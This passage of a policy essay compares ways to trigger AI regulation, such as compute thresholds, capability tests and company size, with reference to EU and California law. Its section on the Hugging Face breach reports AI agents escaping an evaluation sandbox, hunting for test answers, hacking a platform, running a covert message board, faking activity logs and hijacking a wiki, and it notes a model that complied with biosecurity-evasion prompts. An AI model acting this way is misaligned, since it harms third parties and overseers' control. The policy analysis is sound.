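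Harder tasks are expensive to prepare. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to measure how long each task takes people, so one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Few experienced programmers can spare the weeks it would take.

This is a bigger problem for ranking models than for a single legal threshold. If a test truly represents a dangerous ability, it remains useful even when every leading model passes it, because it still separates those models from weaker ones. The regulator needs a harder test only to apply stricter duties to more capable models. A test can also overstate what a model can do. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an AISI network. That network is small and weakly defended, so a model that completes it might still fail against most real companies.

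### Developers who grade themselves

A company that tests its own model has a financial reason to use weak elicitation or interpret an ambiguous result in its own favor. OpenAI nevertheless gave GPT-6.2 Astra its highest cyber rating before AISI's result became public. This is evidence that companies don't always grade themselves leniently, but a company might behave differently if a high rating delayed the release or brought heavy legal duties.

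Outside testers can find problems that a developer has missed. SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra without the separate filters that block dangerous biological requests, and the model rarely refused in a test about evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. All the versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. The finding concerned safeguards, but outside testers could also check a company's capability claims if they had versions without safeguards, as SecureBio and AISI did.

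OpenAI wants governments to strengthen public institutions' ability to evaluate models before release. Under a voluntary system, public testers would still depend on the company for early access. A law could guarantee access and let the regulator choose the tests, but the regulator would need enough specialists to run them.

### Sparse models, students and large inference budgets

A capability test doesn't need to be corrected for sparsity. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a sparse model, used just less pretraining compute than the EU threshold. AISI found that V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 performed about as well in cyber tests as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A capability threshold set at the level of those closed models would have covered V4-Pro, or nearly covered it.

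The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, so regulators who test closed models first now get less warning. If a gap of four to seven months also applied to Zero Energy, an open-weight model could solve it by the middle of 2027. AISI cautions that its comparison doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat more recent jumps in ability, such as Mythos Preview's.

Distilled models are harder to track because so many people can make them. A hacking or biology test would measure a distilled model (the student) directly, so the regulator would not need to trace its teacher's compute. The regulator could save effort by comparing students with models it has already tested. If the teacher is well below the capability threshold and the student scores consistently lower than the teacher, the student probably needs no further testing. That inference becomes unsafe if the developer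 gives the student more training in a dangerous subject, since further training has improved distilled models before.

A larger inference budget can change the same model's test result. A rule that covered models scoring at least 80% on the hacking challenges that Kassianik and colleagues used would exempt DeepSeek-V4-Flash if each attempt were limited to $0.80, but cover it if the limit were $2.10. A legal test therefore has to specify a budget as well as a score.

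That budget should reflect what a serious attacker would spend, which may be hundreds or thousands of dollars for a valuable target. As tokens become cheaper, the same sum buys a longer attempt, and a model that once failed the test may pass it. A company that hosts its own model can restrict it after a new test, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. An open-weight model would therefore need a larger test budget or a lower pass mark before release.

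## Triggers based on the developer

A regulator can test a model only if it knows the model exists. A trigger based on the developer addresses this by applying duties to all of a company's models, released or not, once the company's research spending, revenue or computing capacity passes a threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, make a detailed case for triggers based on the developer. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is an illustration, and a legislature could choose another or count only spending on compute. The revoked US executive order used a related test, the theoretical capacity of a computing cluster, for one of its reporting duties.

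### The argument for regulating companies

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Many risks of advanced AI come from a developer's activities as a whole, and not from one model.
2. Technical measures such as training compute are poor proxies for danger and hard to define in law.
3. Experts don't yet agree on which properties of a model are dangerous or how to measure them.
4. A few large companies do the most advanced work, and that group changes more slowly than its models do.
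5. So the law should select those companies and oversee their riskiest activities together.

To support the first premise, Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a company that lets a foreign government steal a powerful training method, and another that fails to stop an employee from sabotaging its safety systems. No test of a model would reveal either failure. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if one is a skilled agent and the other is weak but has dangerous biological knowledge that the first lacks. American law often regulates banks as companies for a similar reason. A bank's later conduct can make a safe product risky, while a drug that has shipped rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does next.

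The evidence on sparse models, distillation and reasoning supports the second premise. Ball and Ramakrishnan also raise a question about automated research: if a model above the threshold discovers a better architecture, and the company uses that architecture to train a new model below the threshold, should the law cover the new model? They accept that such questions can be answered, but expect each state to answer them differently.

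Their third premise is also an objection to capability triggers. If finding a dangerous ability brings new duties, a developer has a reason not to look for one. A law can remove much of that incentive by making tests for dangerous abilities compulsory, but it then needs some other trigger to determine who must run them.

The fourth premise is only partly right. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten companies at the American frontier, and the leading companies have stayed mostly the same, but their spending has grown enormously. By Epoch AI's estimate, Anthropic spent more than twenty times as much on compute in one quarter of 2026 as in all of 2023. A fixed dollar threshold would therefore also cover more companies every year, although legislators can follow spending more easily than training methods.

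### Inside one company

Suppose a company that spends $2 billion a year on AI research has three models: an unreleased teacher trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a sparse model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and a student fine-tuned from a small base model with 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Only the teacher exceeds the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A trigger based on the company's research spending covers all three, and nobody has to decide how much of the teacher's compute to count toward the student.

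The law also doesn't have to define when a modified model becomes a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that companies report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency they find in the models they are training, storing or deploying. Between reports, a company would have to disclose any major decision likely to increase capability greatly.

The regulator still has to decide which models to examine first, because a large company may keep thousands of experimental versions. Training compute and quick capability tests can help it choose, and mistakes in that choice matter less because the company remains under supervision whichever model the regulator picks.

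Research spending is hard to measure because companies use the same chips for research and for serving customers. Counting safety research towards the threshold would also discourage it in companies just below. A spending test could exempt that research, as Casper and colleagues would exempt it from a compute count. Companies might also divide their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for when to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms.

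### Three harder cases

#### A small laboratory that distils from a rival

A company trigger covers the rival if the rival is large enough, but it does not cover the laboratory. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute would cost about $2.3 million, so $1 billion would pay for more than 400 such runs. A laboratory has other costs, but it could still train a strong model for a small fraction of the spending threshold. New York's 2025 distillation clause would have covered only the more expensive of these student models.

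Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no "very good answer" for dangerous systems behind the frontier. They suggest that a separate company-based regime might work if only a manageable number of firms were developing such systems, and otherwise favour investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. Foreign laboratories are also a problem under any trigger. CEPS (2026), a European think tank, warns that Chinese open models are approaching the frontier with weaker safeguards and are harder for Western regulators to reach.

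#### An open-weight model changed by strangers

The original developer may be large enough for a developer-based trigger to cover, but the people who download its model usually aren't. The law firm BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* explains that, under the EU guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Someone who removes a model's refusals with a little fine-tuning may well not meet that standard and would fall far below any spending threshold.

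The law could require large developers, before publishing a model's weights, to test what others could make the model do. This would help with future releases by large companies, but not with models already on people's computers or those that small laboratories publish.

#### A rich company with harmless products

A revenue test on its own would cover supermarkets. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text avoids this by counting only research aimed at models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a typical person. A bank could therefore spend $2 billion on fraud detection without being covered. The text would still needlessly cover a retailer that spent the same amount on a mediocre general-purpose assistant. Light reporting duties would cost the retailer little, but compulsory audits might cost it a lot.

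Weak models can still cause harm if enough people use them. To address risks such as bias in these models, the EU's Joint Research Centre has proposed a trigger based on reach, the number of people who interact directly with a model. Compute thresholds and hacking tests don't measure reach.

### Models that companies use only internally

Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* why unreleased models need attention. Companies often run internal versions with fewer safeguards and more access, such as permission to change code or launch training runs. They can also modify these models continuously, and there is no release date on which to check them. Customers, journalists and outside researchers never see these models, so they can't report problems with them.

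Laws in California and New York do address internal use, but Kwon and Casper find that neither law defines key terms such as "extensively" or gives regulators an independent way to verify what companies report. New York requires developers to register, which identifies the companies but not their internal systems. A federal bill introduced in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the government enforce its rules only when a company releases a system externally.

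### The Hugging Face breach

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 was a real test of regulatory coverage. During internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* attributes the breach mainly to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

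The models were looking for the answers to the test. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* describes how copies of the model turned an internal tool for distributing software into a message board and shared working exploits on it. OpenAI reset the board and closed the flaws behind it, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found the board and 700 joined the attack.

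OpenAI itself disclosed the breach. The model's training compute, its unreleased status or the legal definition of an incident might each have left a regulator with no right to a report. The sources point to different reasons in California and the EU.

#### California: the definition of an incident

At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, Mission Local reports. This was the threshold for a critical safety incident, not the compute threshold. Such incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. An analysis for the California Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A break-in that injured nobody doesn't fit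 these definitions.

The Institute for Law & AI is less certain than the state official, calling the answer "far from clear". It notes that three of the four categories of reportable incident require actual harm. The fourth covers dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model, which Mission Local says must occur outside an evaluation. The agents faked parts of their activity logs, but did so during a cybersecurity evaluation, so this category probably leaves the most room for dispute. New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents the same way as California.

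The breach could fall under SB 53 even though the model was unreleased. The law requires incident reports to state whether internal use of a frontier model was involved, so it must cover more than released models.

Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has blamed the 10^26 FLOP threshold for leaving the incident outside the rules, but California's official gave a different reason. On the state's reading, the hack would not have been reportable even if the model's training took more than 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI's description of the model's scale doesn't show whether it did. If training took less, compute would be an additional reason why SB 53 didn't apply.

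#### The EU: release status

Küsters traces the gap in the EU to two provisions of the AI Act, without reference to training compute. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, and the Article 55 duty to report serious incidents applies to models already on the market. OpenAI was still testing the research model and had not released it.

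Other lawyers dispute how far the exemption for unreleased models extends. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models a company never releases publicly. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads Article 2(8) as exempting only work that comes before any deployment, internal or external. On that reading, the answer depends on whether OpenAI had already deployed the research model internally. The law firm Weil takes a narrower view of the Act's scope in *Are you a GPAI model provider*, saying that purely internal models generally fall outside it unless they are essential to a product or service or affect people's rights.

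OpenAI did file an EU incident report about a separate case, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nobody has said which obligation the report was meant to meet. OpenAI has also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which has its own reporting deadlines, so the filing doesn't establish how the Act treats unreleased models.

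#### Would a company trigger have helped?

OpenAI is large enough to meet any of the company tests discussed here. In the EU, a law covering all of a large developer's activities would have avoided the argument over release status. In California, on the state's reading, such a law would have changed nothing, because developers had no duty to report a break-in that injured nobody. A trigger only determines who has duties, so legislators still have to write duties that fit the danger.

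Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. If Wiener is right, SB 1047 would have done better because of its stronger duties, which included annual outside audits, rather than a wider trigger. Both bills used the same compute threshold.

### OpenAI's request to change SB 53

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had previously lobbied against. According to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026), the company wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

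This definition doesn't require death or injury, so it would cover the Hugging Face breach if the model counted as a frontier model. It might not cover the German wiki incident, because the agents stole nothing. The reported request also keeps the compute threshold, so an internal model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP could do the same thing without falling under the new duty.

The change might favour OpenAI commercially. *OpenAI asks for more regulation after its own cybersecurity incident* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an AI executive who doubts that competitors could absorb the cost as easily as OpenAI. OpenAI says its new controls took substantial engineering work and delayed research. SB 53's revenue test could limit that burden if the new duties applied only to large developers.

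### Combining compute with company size

Most of SB 53's requirements apply only when a developer meets both the compute and revenue tests, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains. Legislators added the revenue test to protect startups. A July 2025 analysis for the California Assembly lists the revenue threshold as $100 million a year, but the final law set it at $500 million.

Regulating a model only if it meets two tests covers fewer harmless models but misses more dangerous ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a compute test selects 80 of 100 dangerous models and 100 of 1,000 harmless ones, while a company-size test selects 70 of the dangerous models and 200 of the harmless ones. If the tests are independent, requiring both selects 56 dangerous models and 20 harmless ones, while requiring either one selects 94 dangerous models and 280 harmless ones. Real tests overlap because rich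 companies train most of the largest models, so combining them usually changes the result less than in this example.

| Test | Where it appears | Error it reduces | Error it adds or leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^26 and revenue above $500 million | California's main duties; New York from 2027 | Covers fewer small companies | Misses well-funded laboratories with few sales, and large companies' models below 10^26 |
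| Compute above 10^26 and training cost above $100 million | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Covers fewer models as compute gets cheaper | Misses capable models that are cheap to train |
| Compute above 10^25 and a test of revenue or research spending | Anthropic's federal proposal | Misses fewer efficient models from large companies | Misses strong models below 10^25 and small developers |
| Research spending above $1 billion | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text | Misses none of a large company's models | Misses small laboratories; covers big spenders with weak models |
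| At least one model above 10^26 | An option that Ball and Ramakrishnan mention | Covers the same company's smaller models too | Misses companies that never train such a model |

California's revenue test selects large companies, but the law's main duties still apply only to models above 10^26 FLOP, which leaves out most of Anthropic's 2026 models however much the company earns. A rule that covered all of a company's models once one exceeded 10^26 FLOP might include them, because Anthropic's Mythos may be above that threshold.

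If Jared Kaplan is right that a developer could stay at the frontier without a run above 10^26 FLOP, a law triggered only by such a run would not cover that developer. A research-spending test still would, because the developer would have to pay for its experiments and smaller runs.
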